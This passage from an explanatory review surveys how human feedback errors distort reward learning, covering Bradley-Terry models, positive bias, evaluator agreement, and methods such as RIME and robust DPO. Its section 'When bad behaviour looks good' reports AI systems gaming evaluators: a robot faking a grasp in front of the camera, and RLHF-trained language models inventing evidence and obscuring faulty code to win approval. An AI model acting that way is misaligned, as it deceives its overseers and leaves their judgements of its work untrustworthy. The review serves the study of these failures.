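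| Christiano and colleagues | As a misjudged comparison or a random answer | Contractors, the researchers, and a program that never erred | Only for the random answers |
| TAMER | As one more rating to average | Human trainers | The model has no error rate |
| Advise | As an event with probability 1 − C | A program, either perfect or with a chosen error rate | Yes |

Assuming the same error everywhere is a more serious simplification than it looks. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert confused people. If so, answers about that game were probably less reliable than answers about Pong, but their model used the same 10 per cent for both. The reliability of Xu and colleagues' brain-signal labels also varied. Their decoder recognised 77 per cent of the mistakes in which the agent moved to a new cell and 72 per cent of those in which it stayed where it was.

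The only criticism that applies to every method in the table is that it ignores systematic error. This also applies to Xu and colleagues' own method, which assumes that a person is more likely to approve an action the higher its value, the same kind of assumption as in Bradley-Terry. Their method did handle wrong labels better than a simpler one in a test with two volunteers, whose signals the decoder read correctly 71 and 78 per cent of the time. But a model in which errors depend only on value can't represent a trainer who misjudges detours.

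These papers shouldn't be blamed too much for this, because labels alone can't reveal a systematic error. Suppose two people train the maze agent. One wants the shortest route but mistakenly marks down every detour. The other dislikes detours, so she is right to mark them down. They give identical labels, so any algorithm that uses only the labels must learn the same reward from both. To tell them apart, it would need other evidence, such as what the trainers said they wanted or how people tend to misjudge this kind of task.

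### The rationality coefficient

In Bradley-Terry, a clip with a lead of 1 wins 73 per cent of the time. Some people are more careful than that and others less, so a more general version includes a *rationality coefficient*, β (beta):

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R₁ − R₂)))

| β | Chance of choosing a clip with a lead of 1 | Chance of choosing a clip with a lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
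| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.993 | over 0.999 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1 |

A person with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with an infinite β never makes a mistake. Wang and colleagues used a similar number in their language game, but applied it to the player's choice of words, not to her picks. In their example, a player who wants to remove the cyan blocks types "remove cyan" instead of "remove red" with a probability of 0.67 if the number is 1 and 0.8 if it is 2.

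Choices alone can't show what β is, because the formula uses β only multiplied by a difference in reward. A careful person with mild preferences can make the same choices as a careless one with strong preferences. If an algorithm assumes twice the true β, it learns rewards half as large and makes the same predictions.

This often does no harm, since an agent that maximises reward behaves the same way if someone halves all its rewards. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a standard spread before training the agent, which removes any difference in their size. The size matters for a chatbot, because its training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. Halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so the chatbot would change less than its developers intended. The size also matters for an agent that adds the learned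 reward to a reward of its own, because it determines how much the person's opinion counts.

A wrong β has a different effect if the algorithm is given the size of the differences in value. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner values one of two routes 1 point more than the other, and the algorithm is given this difference but not which route she prefers. It starts by treating each route as equally likely to be the one she prefers. Her true β is 1, and in ten choices she picks the left route seven times and the right three times.

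| Assumed β | Probability that left is better after one choice of left | After all ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.993 | almost exactly 1 |

If β is set too high, the algorithm assigns a 99.3 per cent probability to the owner's preferring the route she chose after a single choice, even though she picks the worse route 27 per cent of the time. If that first choice was a mistake and no more were collected, the algorithm would learn the wrong preference. If β is set too low, the result is still uncertain after ten choices. To reach 95 per cent, she would have to choose left 15 more times than right, whereas a lead of three is enough with the correct β.

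Underestimating the teacher's accuracy also hurt the agent in Griffith and colleagues' tests of Advise. When the agent assumed that the labels were 55 per cent accurate and they were actually 80 per cent accurate, it gained almost nothing from them. For two options 1 point apart, those percentages correspond to an assumed β of 0.2 and a true β of about 1.4.

Using one β for several people can cause errors even if it equals their average. Suppose a careful owner with a β of 3 chooses the left route once, and a careless owner with a β of 0.5 chooses the right route three times. If both want the same thing, the evidence for the left route is twice as strong, 3 against 1.5. An algorithm that gives both owners the same β counts three votes against one and chooses the right route.

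### What error-free comparisons cannot reveal

Knox and colleagues' gamble showed that comparisons from a person who never makes mistakes can leave out information an agent needs. An example with three results shows how much the person's mistakes could add. Suppose the cleaning robot can produce a bad, a middling or a good result, which its owner values at 0, 1 and 10. The robot can choose the middling result or take a gamble with an even chance of the good or the bad one. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so the robot should take it.

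Now suppose the values are 0, 9 and 10. The gamble is still worth 5, but the robot should choose the safe option, which is worth 9. An owner who never errs gives the same answers in both cases, that good beats middling and middling beats bad.

Wirth and colleagues faced a similar problem with their method. Many rewards can agree with the same comparisons, even if the differences between options are arbitrarily small. They therefore also made the algorithm favor rewards that put the preferred options well ahead. This helps the algorithm choose one reward, but the size of the lead then depends partly on the researchers' settings rather than on the person's feedback.

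Plain Bradley-Terry has the opposite problem with a perfect teacher. Because she never picks the worse option, a larger difference between scores always fits her answers a little better, so the differences grow until the program stops training or a penalty on large values limits them. The program ends up with a definite score for each of the three results, but the scores are a poor measure of how much she prefers one to another.

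Now suppose the owner does make mistakes, with a β of 0.2 that the algorithm knows, and compares each neighbouring pair 100 times:

| True values | Times middling beats bad | Times good beats middling | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10 | about 55 | about 86 | Gamble |
| 0, 9, 10 | about 86 | about 55 | Play safe |

To recover the differences, the algorithm takes the logarithm of the odds and divides it by β. Odds of 55 to 45 give ln(55/45) / 0.2, or about 1, and odds of 86 to 14 give about 9. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the typical error in these estimates is between 1 and 1.5 points, which is small enough to easily tell the two cases apart. The robot doesn't need the right β to decide about this gamble, because a wrong β would scale both differences by the same factor and the decision depends only on which is larger.

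The algorithm needs the right kind of error model. Suppose the values of bad, middling and good are 0, 1 and 10, β is 1, and one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. The owner then prefers middling to bad 71 per cent of the time and good to middling 95 per cent. An algorithm that uses plain Bradley-Terry, without accounting for random answers, would estimate the values at about 0, 0.9 and 3.8. It underestimates the large difference much more than the small one because it treats errors on an easy comparison as evidence that the options are close in value.

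The robot would still get the even gamble right. But if the gamble had only a 15 per cent chance of the good result, its true value would be 1.5, which is better than the middling result, while the robot would value it at 0.57 and turn it down. The owner's mistakes were random, and the algorithm allowed for random mistakes, but its assumption about when they happen was wrong.

A robot would learn nothing from an owner with a β of 0, because the owner's choices would be random. The robot can also learn the size of a preference without relying on mistakes, for example by asking the owner to choose between a certain result and a gamble. If an owner who never errs prefers the middling result to a 5 per cent chance of the good one, but not to a 15 per cent chance, the middling result's value must lie between 0.5 and 1.5.

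Another option is to ask for ratings. Daniel and colleagues preferred them partly because a choice between two grasps carries only one bit and can't express how strong a preference is. They cited a 1956 review by the psychologist George Miller, which found that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about something that varies in one dimension, enough to distinguish roughly 3 to 15 levels. If an owner can use her scale consistently, scoring the three results 0, 1 and 10 tells the robot in three answers what took 200 comparisons to estimate.

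## How do real people's evaluations go wrong?

Most of the methods so far assume that trainers judge what the agent has just done and make only random mistakes. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether people behave this way. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Participants dragged a bar with the mouse to send the robot a number between −1 and 1. They could click on an object first to show that the number was about that object, but they couldn't tell the robot what to do. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake the robot could make by itself afterwards. All but one succeeded.

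### Too much praise, and too early

On average, 69.8 per cent of each participant's messages were positive. Most participants gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was still acting more or less at random.

Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people may have been encouraging the robot, as they would a child, or may have given up on blame because it seemed to do nothing. This kind of learning program doesn't visibly react to a single message. Later experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) are consistent with the second explanation. According to a summary by MacQuarrie (2012), participants felt less ignored when the robot could undo an action they disliked, and the robot learned faster. In another version, participants could reward the robot itself instead of its surroundings, and they gave praise and blame more equally.

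People also praised actions the robot hadn't taken yet. The instructions described the messages as feedback, but for eight of the 18 participants, fewer than half of the messages about an object concerned the one the robot had last used. The clearest evidence is that 15 participants gave praise about an empty bowl or baking tray on a shelf the robot was facing. An empty container on a shelf showed no progress on the task, so the praise could only mean "use this next".

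The program credited this praise to whatever the robot had just done, so if the robot had just put down the flour, praise for the bowl taught it to put down flour. TAMER's correction for slow reactions wouldn't help, because it credits feedback to earlier steps. When Thomaz and Breazeal let participants give guidance separately from feedback, the robot needed 39 per cent fewer actions to learn the task.

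Participants sent more messages per action as the first three quarters of the session went on, although the researchers had expected feedback to decline. By the third quarter, many were sending about one message for every action. In interviews, they said they had realised that their feedback was working. Many also stopped sending messages about particular objects after correctly noticing that these messages had no special effect. People's feedback therefore depends on how they think the agent learns, as well as on how well it has been performing. The MIT Media Lab's web page for the project, *Sophie's Kitchen*, recommends making the agent's intentions visible, for example by having it look at an object before picking it up.

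### Why praise can stop an agent from finishing

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone looked for the same positive bias in records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents. Forty-five had given more praise than blame, and one had given equal amounts. Eight of the 27 Tetris trainers had agents that couldn't clear ten lines a game, and in many cases not even one, but they still gave more praise than blame.

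This does little harm to a TAMER agent, which ignores later ratings, but it is a serious problem for an agent that adds them up. Suppose a trainer rates every step +1 or −1, and 70 per cent of her ratings are praise, about the share in the cake game. The average step then earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the agent keeps moving without ever finishing, it collects

0.4 + 0.4γ + 0.4γ² + … = 0.4 / (1 − γ)

An agent one step from the target will finish only if the praise for finishing is worth more than this.

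| Discount factor γ | Value of never finishing | Presses of +1 needed on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 41 |
| 1 | Unlimited | No number is enough |

Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem. To test it, they used models of 19 people's ratings from the Mountain Car task as the reward for an agent that looks ahead. With γ at 1, the agent ended up never reaching the top of the hill in the time allowed with any of the 19 models. With γ at 0.99, it failed with 18 of them. The failing agent was also collecting more predicted praise than when it did the task well.

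Those people had trained agents that considered only the next rating, and they might have trained differently if the agents had also considered later ratings. So in a second experiment, 42 people trained agents that each used one of the table's five discount factors during training. The task was a maze whose shortest route took 19 moves. Agents succeeded less often as the discount factor (γ) rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), but the groups of seven to ten people were too small to show a difference between 0 and 0.7.

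Some trainers adapted. A third of the trainers didn't give more praise than blame, and one, whose agent had a γ of 0.9, reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But 35 of the 42 sets of ratings still contained at least one loop that would reward an agent for circling forever if γ were 1. Even among people who mostly gave blame, half had created such a loop.

The problem arises partly because reaching the target ends the attempt and cuts off all further praise. Knox and Stone (2014) later made simple tasks continue after the agent reached the target, which reduced the problem and in some cases solved it.

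### Praise as a message

Trainers who create these loops presumably don't want the agent to go in circles. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) that a trainer gives a reward to tell the learner that a step was right, not to reinforce the step, and expects the learner to work out what she wants.

In their first experiment, 39 Mechanical Turk workers helped train 24 virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without stepping on the garden. Each dog took one step on a grid of nine tiles, and the participant rated the step on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats. Because every step came from a different dog, a dog's earlier behaviour couldn't affect the ratings, as it had in the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues.

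The researchers also asked whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing. For example, 25 of the 39 participants thought a dog would choose two scoldings followed by two praises. The researchers used these answers to check for loops according to each participant's own view of what a dog enjoys, and found that 36 of the 39 had given ratings that would make at least one loop worth repeating. One such loop took the dog along the path, through the garden and back to where it started. Its ratings still added up to +1.20 on average, on a scale where a few treats counted as 1.

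Across all the possible steps, these participants' average rating was −0.03, almost exactly neutral. A loop can exist without any overall bias toward praise because the agent chooses its own route and can keep returning to the highest-rated steps. Subtracting each trainer's average rating wouldn't remove the loop.

The type of reward made little difference either. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 more people. Half used only physical rewards and punishments, such as a rub or a shock, and the other half used only praise and scolding. Thirty-six of the 40 people in the first group created a loop, as did 35 of the 40 in the second.

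Participants mostly followed one of two strategies. Fifteen rated whether each step was the right one. Another 16 rated whether the dog was allowed on the tile it had stepped onto, so they praised a dog for walking along the path in the wrong direction. Advise counts labels as votes on whether an action is right, which is what the first group meant by them. But it would also count the second group's praise as votes for walking away from the house. Most of the 16 had mentioned the house when asked to describe the goal, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the task.

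One-step lessons are artificial, but an earlier paper from the same project, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), found that people also used feedback as communication when teaching a learner over time. The 2019 paper reached the same conclusion in further experiments, including some in which people trained real learning algorithms. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same thing.

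Much of what looks like human error in these experiments is therefore a mismatch between what the person means and what the algorithm assumes. Praise for each correct step works well as instructions, even though it makes a bad reward function. The mismatch is a weaker explanation for the 16 people who praised steps in the wrong direction, because their ratings mislead an algorithm under either interpretation.

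### Does a cute robot get more praise?

Ratings might also depend on things that have nothing to do with behaviour. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, tested whether people rate a cute robot more kindly. They attached a tablet to a robot with a mechanical arm and displayed either a face with large eyes in the middle or one with smaller eyes higher up. Fourteen people watched recordings of the robot with each face trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place, and pressed one key for good and another for bad. The robot failed in half of the recordings.

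Participants rated the first face cuter, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 2.79. They gave the robot with that face an average of 2.65 positive presses for every negative one, compared with 1.71 for the other robot. But this difference in feedback wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.061), even with a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value. Eggers and colleagues acknowledge in their results that the difference wasn't significant, but they conclude that cuteness has a statistical effect on feedback.

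The order in which people saw the robots also influenced their opinions, and the robot's gripper broke partway through the study. The study doesn't establish the effect, though it is plausible, and one participant said that the robot "is trying his best". The results are better evidence of a general positive bias, because people gave both robots more praise than blame even though half the attempts failed.

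### How often do evaluators agree?

Most requests to a chatbot have no single best answer, so researchers usually measure how often two people choose the same answer from a pair. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues found that the researchers agreed with each other on which of two summaries was better about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper on following instructions reported agreement rates of 72.6 per cent among the contractors who supplied the training data and 77.3 per cent among a separate group. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues gave their contractors less detailed guidance, and the contractors agreed with the company's researchers only about 63 per cent of the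 time.

More expertise doesn't necessarily raise these figures by much. For *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI test based on real work tasks, experienced professionals compared work from their own occupations, some by people and some by AI models, and agreed with each other about 71 per cent of the time. The tasks were longer and harder to judge than a summary, so this doesn't show that experts are less reliable than contractors.

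An agreement rate can't show why people disagree. Suppose two people agree 73 per cent of the time. Perhaps one answer in each pair really is better, and each person independently picks it 84 per cent of the time. They would then agree with a probability of

0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73

But perhaps nobody makes mistakes, and 84 per cent of people prefer one answer and 16 per cent the other. Two people chosen at random would still agree 73 per cent of the time.

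Developers can correct for carelessness by collecting several labels for each pair and using the majority. But if people really disagree, the majority label hides what the other 16 per cent want, and collecting more labels only measures the split more precisely. A reward model trained on everyone's labels can't distinguish carelessness from disagreement, because Bradley-Terry treats any split as a sign that the answers are close in value.

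One way to tell them apart is to ask the same person about the same pair again after she has forgotten her first choice. If she was careless, she would repeat that choice only 73 per cent of the time, whereas if she has a settled preference, she would always repeat it. Real evaluators probably fall somewhere in between.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted disagreements between evaluators in two collections of chatbot comparisons by their cause. Some were mistakes, but most had other causes, such as unclear requests or different tastes in style. If a user asks for "a short poem about the sea", one evaluator may reasonably prefer four lines and another twelve.

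### When labels contradict the task's reward

In simulated tasks, researchers can also check people's answers against the task's reward formula. Yang and colleagues did this for two sets of human comparisons of a simulated robot hand turning a pen. They found that 60 per cent of the labels in one set and 55 per cent in the other contradicted the reward, and they describe the labels as "exceptionally noisy".

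Carelessness alone doesn't easily explain figures this high, because someone who chose at random would contradict the reward only half the time. Some of the excess could be luck if there were few labels. With 100 labels, for example, random choices would produce at least 55 contradictions about 18 per cent of the time, and at least 60 about 3 per cent of the time. If the excess isn't luck, people were consistently judging something other than the total reward.

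People can reasonably prefer a clip with a lower total reward. Suppose the reward at each moment measures how closely the pen matches its target position. In clip A, the pen starts close to the target and slips away, earning 9, 6 and 3, for a total of 18. In clip B, it starts far away and turns toward the target, earning 2, 5 and 8, for a total of 15. Many people would choose B because the hand is making progress. Knox and colleagues described this kind of judgement with their regret model, but a comparison with total reward would count it as an error.

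The task's reward formula can also be wrong, as it was for Lee and colleagues' robot that walked on one leg. A person who gave that walk a low rating would be right, even though the rating contradicted the formula.

To test how much wrong labels matter, Yang and colleagues reversed some of the labels in a different task that used a four-legged robot. All the methods they tested got worse as the share of reversed labels approached half. They concluded that the quality of the human labels was the main limit on their results with the pen.

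The scores on the pen tasks don't fully support that explanation. Their method scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two datasets, even though most of the labels contradicted the reward used to calculate those scores. An agent that had learned only to do the opposite of what earns reward should have scored badly. But on these tasks, the method also trained the agent to imitate the recorded behaviour, and it may have learned much of its skill that way. The scores therefore can't show whether the labellers were careless or followed a different standard. A better test would be to have several people compare the same clips. If they agreed with each other and still contradicted the reward, they would probably share a standard that the reward formula leaves out.

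### When bad behaviour looks good

Sometimes an evaluator uses the right standard but can't see whether the behaviour meets it. *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), OpenAI's blog post about the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Evaluators couldn't tell the difference from that angle, so they rewarded both real and fake grasps, and the fake grasp was presumably easier to learn.

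The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. Asking more people to watch the same video wouldn't have helped, because they would all have had the same poor view. The evaluators' judgments are easier to call errors than the pen labels are, because the evaluators would have changed them if they had seen the hand from the side.

A chatbot's answer can be misleading in a similar way if checking it takes more time or knowledge than the evaluator has. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are right, and evaluators accept 90 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, or 65 per cent overall. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that evaluators accept 64 per cent of them, the overall figure rises to 77 per cent. The chatbot has improved by the measure used in training, although it gives no more right answers than before.

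In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs, using rewards that stood in for human approval. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs.

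The researchers hadn't asked the models to deceive anyone. In the question task, the trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence to support wrong answers. In the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try. People with more time might have caught more mistakes, but time limits are normal when developers pay for thousands of judgements.

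*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that training on human feedback made chatbots significantly more prone to making claims without regard to whether they are true. An evaluator who can't check a claim can only judge how good it sounds, so a confident guess can win her approval as easily as a fact.

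## What do errors do to the trained agent, and what reduces the damage?

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner picks the better of two clips, but a faulty button reverses one answer in ten, whichever clips she has watched. If she prefers the first clip with probability p and the button reverses an answer with probability e, the program records a preference for the first clip with probability

(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

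When e is 0.1, this probability always lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a clip with a lead of 2 should win 88 per cent of the time, but the program records it as the winner only 80 per cent of the time. A reward model that doesn't account for the button's errors therefore infers a lead of ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.4. A lead of 6 shrinks to about 2.2, which is roughly the largest lead the model can infer.

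| Labels reversed | A lead of 2 looks like | A lead of 6 looks like | Labels needed, compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 6.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 25 times |

The last column is 1/(1 − 2e)² and applies to clips that are close in value. Errors multiply the better clip's edge over an even split by 1 − 2e, and detecting an edge half as large takes four times as many labels.

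As long as e is below one half, the better clip still wins most of its comparisons, so enough labels will show which of two clips is better. They won't show by how much, which matters when the robot has to weigh one outcome against another. Suppose cleaning a patch is worth 2 and breaking a vase is worth −6, and the program has learned each value from comparisons with a clip in which nothing happens. With 10 per cent of labels reversed, it estimates the values as 1.4 and −2.2. Cleaning two patches and breaking a vase is worth −2, but the program values it at +0.6, so the robot breaks the vase. If the owner also compared that run directly with doing nothing, those labels would pull the estimates back toward the true values.

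### Errors that depend on the behaviour

A trainer's dislike of detours does more damage than a faulty button. Suppose a necessary detour in the maze scores 2 higher than walking into a dead end, so an unbiased trainer would choose it 88 per cent of the time. If this trainer reverses her judgement in 70 per cent of these comparisons, she chooses the detour with probability 0.7 + (1 − 1.4) × 0.88, or 0.35. The program then estimates that the detour is worse by 0.6, and more labels only make this wrong estimate more precise. Yet her overall error rate is only 3.5 per cent if one comparison in twenty involves a detour and she makes no other mistakes.

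The order can also reverse when every error rate is below half. Suppose cleaning under the sofa is worth 2 and cleaning the open floor is worth 1.5, each compared with doing nothing. The owner can't see well under the sofa, so she gets 30 per cent of the sofa comparisons wrong and none of the floor comparisons. The program assigns 0.6 to the sofa and 1.5 to the floor, so the robot leaves the dirt under the sofa.

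Some errors that depend on the behaviour being judged are nearly harmless. If an owner misranks two runs only when they are almost equally good, the robot loses little by following her ranking. The error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless we also know which comparisons are wrong.

### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

To measure the damage, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. Most of them therefore use a program as the teacher and add errors on purpose. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a standard set of such teachers. Three of the four researchers had also developed PEBBLE. The teachers use the task's true reward and follow four steps:

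1. If neither clip's total reward reaches a minimum, the teacher skips the pair.
2. If the two totals are nearly equal, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a clip with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, using an adjustable rationality coefficient.
4. It then reverses its answer with probability ε.

Lee and colleagues started with a perfect teacher and changed one setting at a time to create five others. One chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities (using a coefficient of 1), one reversed 10 per cent of its answers, one could skip comparisons, one could call ties, and one was short-sighted. The short-sighted teacher gave each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carried about half the total weight. The thresholds for skips and ties were a tenth of the average reward the current agent earned in a clip of that length, so they rose as the agent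 improved.

Lee and colleagues trained simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to walk, and a robot arm to press a button and to sweep an object into a hole. They used PEBBLE and their own version of the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues, training agents ten times for each teacher. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect teacher and with those that skipped or called ties, but often did poorly with the two teachers that could pick the worse clip. On the four-legged robot, the hardest of the walking tasks, the teachers that skipped or called ties were more useful than the perfect teacher.

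In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) later ran PEBBLE with four of these teachers. The walking scores are out of 1,000, and the last column shows the success rate for a robot arm hammering in a nail.

| Teacher | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 37% |
| Calls ties | 931 | 743 | 53% |
| Skips poor pairs | 904 | 776 | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 48% |

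These are averages of five runs that varied widely, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But ties and skips never did worse than perfect labels, probably because a perfect teacher has to choose even when one clip scores 10.0 and the other 9.9, and the loss then pushes the two totals apart as if the difference were large. A tie trains the reward model to score the clips about equally, which is more accurate. A short-sighted teacher hurt the two-legged robot's performance but made almost no difference to the four-legged one's. Walking is repetitive, so the end of a clip usually resembles the rest. The result might be different for a task with a serious mistake early in the clip.

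A shortage of labels may partly explain why 10 per cent of wrong labels does so much harm. The order of the clips should survive that many errors when labels are plentiful, but Lee and colleagues gave the PEBBLE agents that learned to walk only 500 to 2,000 labels, and a neural network can memorise individual mistakes. The shortage explains less for the PEBBLE agents that controlled a robot arm, which had 10,000 or more. The agent also practises on the flawed reward and then produces the next clips for the teacher to judge, so early mistakes affect what the teacher sees.

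Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, a common remedy that records each choice as 0.95 against 0.05 instead of 1 against 0, but it barely helped. When the reward model strongly favours the clip that the label rejects, smoothing reduces the label's effect on the training update only from 1 to 0.95. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers changes the model's predicted probability instead of the label, and it reduces the same effect almost to nothing.

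### Repeated labels and separate error rates

If people make random errors in 20 per cent of comparisons, asking three of them and taking the majority gives the wrong answer when all three are wrong or exactly two are:

0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.104

Taking the majority vote of three people roughly halves a 20 per cent error rate, to 10.4 per cent, but requires three times as many labels. By the rule in the first table, 300 different comparisons with 20 per cent errors are worth about 300 × 0.6², or 108, perfect ones. Using the same 300 labels for 100 majority votes gives the equivalent of only about 63. A reward model that can pool evidence from many comparisons should therefore usually get new pairs rather than repeats. Repeats make more sense when good pairs are scarce, or when the developer wants to find out how often people err. They can make errors more common when people share a bias.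 If each person misjudges detours 70 per cent of the time, the majority of three does so 78 per cent of the time.

A program can also estimate a separate error rate for each person, even if it never sees a correct answer. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 86 per cent of pairs, Ana and Carl on 68 per cent, and Ben and Carl on 66 per cent. If their errors are independent, then for each two people

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e₁) × (1 − 2e₂)

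The three left-hand sides are 0.72, 0.36 and 0.32. For Ana, (1 − 2e)² is 0.72 × 0.36 / 0.32, or 0.81, so her error rate e is 5 per cent. The same calculation gives 10 per cent for Ben and 30 per cent for Carl. Dawid and Skene published a general method of this kind in 1979.

The program then weights each vote by ln((1 − e)/e), which is 2.9 for Ana and 0.85 for Carl, so Ana's vote outweighs three votes like Carl's. This solves the earlier problem of a careless owner outvoting a careful one. But it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so if Ben and Carl both dislike detours and Ana doesn't, she will look like the careless one.

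Modelling differences between people can also take many more labels. Cheng and colleagues say that Xue and colleagues' method for learning from people with diverse preferences needed about 100 times as many labels as they used in their own experiments.

### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, she can adjust the loss so that the errors cancel on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan did this for direct preference optimization in 2024, in *Provably Robust DPO*. Write L(chosen) for the ordinary loss on the recorded choice and L(rejected) for the loss if the label had been the other way round. The corrected loss is

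[(1 − e) × L(chosen) − e × L(rejected)] / (1 − 2e)

When e is 0.1, the corrected loss is 1.125 × L(chosen) − 0.125 × L(rejected). If the model gives the better answer a probability of 0.73, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a reversed one. The corrected loss is 0.19 for the correct label and 1.44 for the reversed one. Over nine correct labels and one reversed one, the corrected loss averages 0.31, exactly the same as the ordinary loss when all ten labels are correct.

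The correction strengthens the effect of every label, correct or reversed, without identifying which ones are wrong. The method therefore needs enough data for the correct labels to offset the reversed ones. Chowdhury and colleagues proved, for a simplified class of policies, that the shortfall from the best policy has an upper bound proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. Keeping the same guarantee at error rate e thus takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as with error-free labels, which is the figure in the last column of the first table. In experiments on writing positive film reviews and on a public set of chatbot comparisons, their method coped better with reversed labels than ordinary direct preference optimization.

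The developer also has to know the error rate e. If she assumes 10 per cent and the true rate is 30 per cent, the corrected loss behaves as if 25 per cent of labels were still wrong. If she assumes 30 per cent and the true rate is 10 per cent, the loss overcorrects, and training widens the gap between the two answers without limit. Using one value of e for every comparison also can't correct for a trainer's dislike of detours.

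### Filtering out suspicious labels

Another approach is to try to find and remove the wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label to which the model assigns a very low probability early in training is more likely to be a mistake.

RIME, which Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE, measures how surprising a label is by its ordinary loss, −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model assigned to the recorded choice. It trains on labels whose loss is below a lower threshold, reverses those whose loss is above an upper threshold, and ignores the rest. The upper threshold is 6.9, so RIME reverses a label only if the model assigned it a probability below one in a thousand.

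The lower threshold is based on the smallest loss a reversed label could have. If no correct label has a loss above 0.5, the model gives every correct answer a probability of at least exp(−0.5), or 0.61. A reversed label then has a probability of at most 0.39 and a loss of at least 0.93. RIME approximates this figure using the largest loss among the labels it trusted at the last update, then adds a margin based on how much the losses vary. The margin shrinks during training, so the filter is more lenient while the agent's behaviour is changing fastest.

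All this depends on a reward model that is roughly right from the start. When PEBBLE agents finish their initial exploration, they switch to an untrained reward model. RIME first trains the reward model to predict the reward for exploring, which gives the filter a better starting point and keeps the agent from losing what it learned during exploration.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on three walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with a simulated teacher that reversed up to 30 per cent of its answers. Averaged over five error rates, RIME scored 838 on two-legged walking, compared with 692 for PEBBLE. On four-legged walking, RIME scored 416 and PEBBLE 209. RIME succeeded at pressing a button 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for PEBBLE. The two methods did about equally well on a running task.

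RIME's parts worked much better together than alone. With 30 per cent of labels reversed, plain PEBBLE scored 431 on two-legged walking. Adding only the better start raised this to 483, and adding only the filter raised it to 457, while full RIME reached 741. A much simpler filter, which drops a growing share of the most surprising labels, up to 30 per cent, scored 572 and came close to RIME on two of the other three tasks. Its 30 per cent limit happened to match the true error rate, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

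Filtering doesn't remove the need for more labels. With 500 comparisons, RIME's score on two-legged walking fell from 909 at 10 per cent errors to 493 at 30 per cent, and doubling the comparisons raised it to 741. Methods that try to save labels can be especially fragile. SURF, which also extends PEBBLE, uses its reward model to label extra pairs without asking the teacher, so if the reward model has learned a mistake, the extra labels repeat it. SURF averaged only 211 on the same task.

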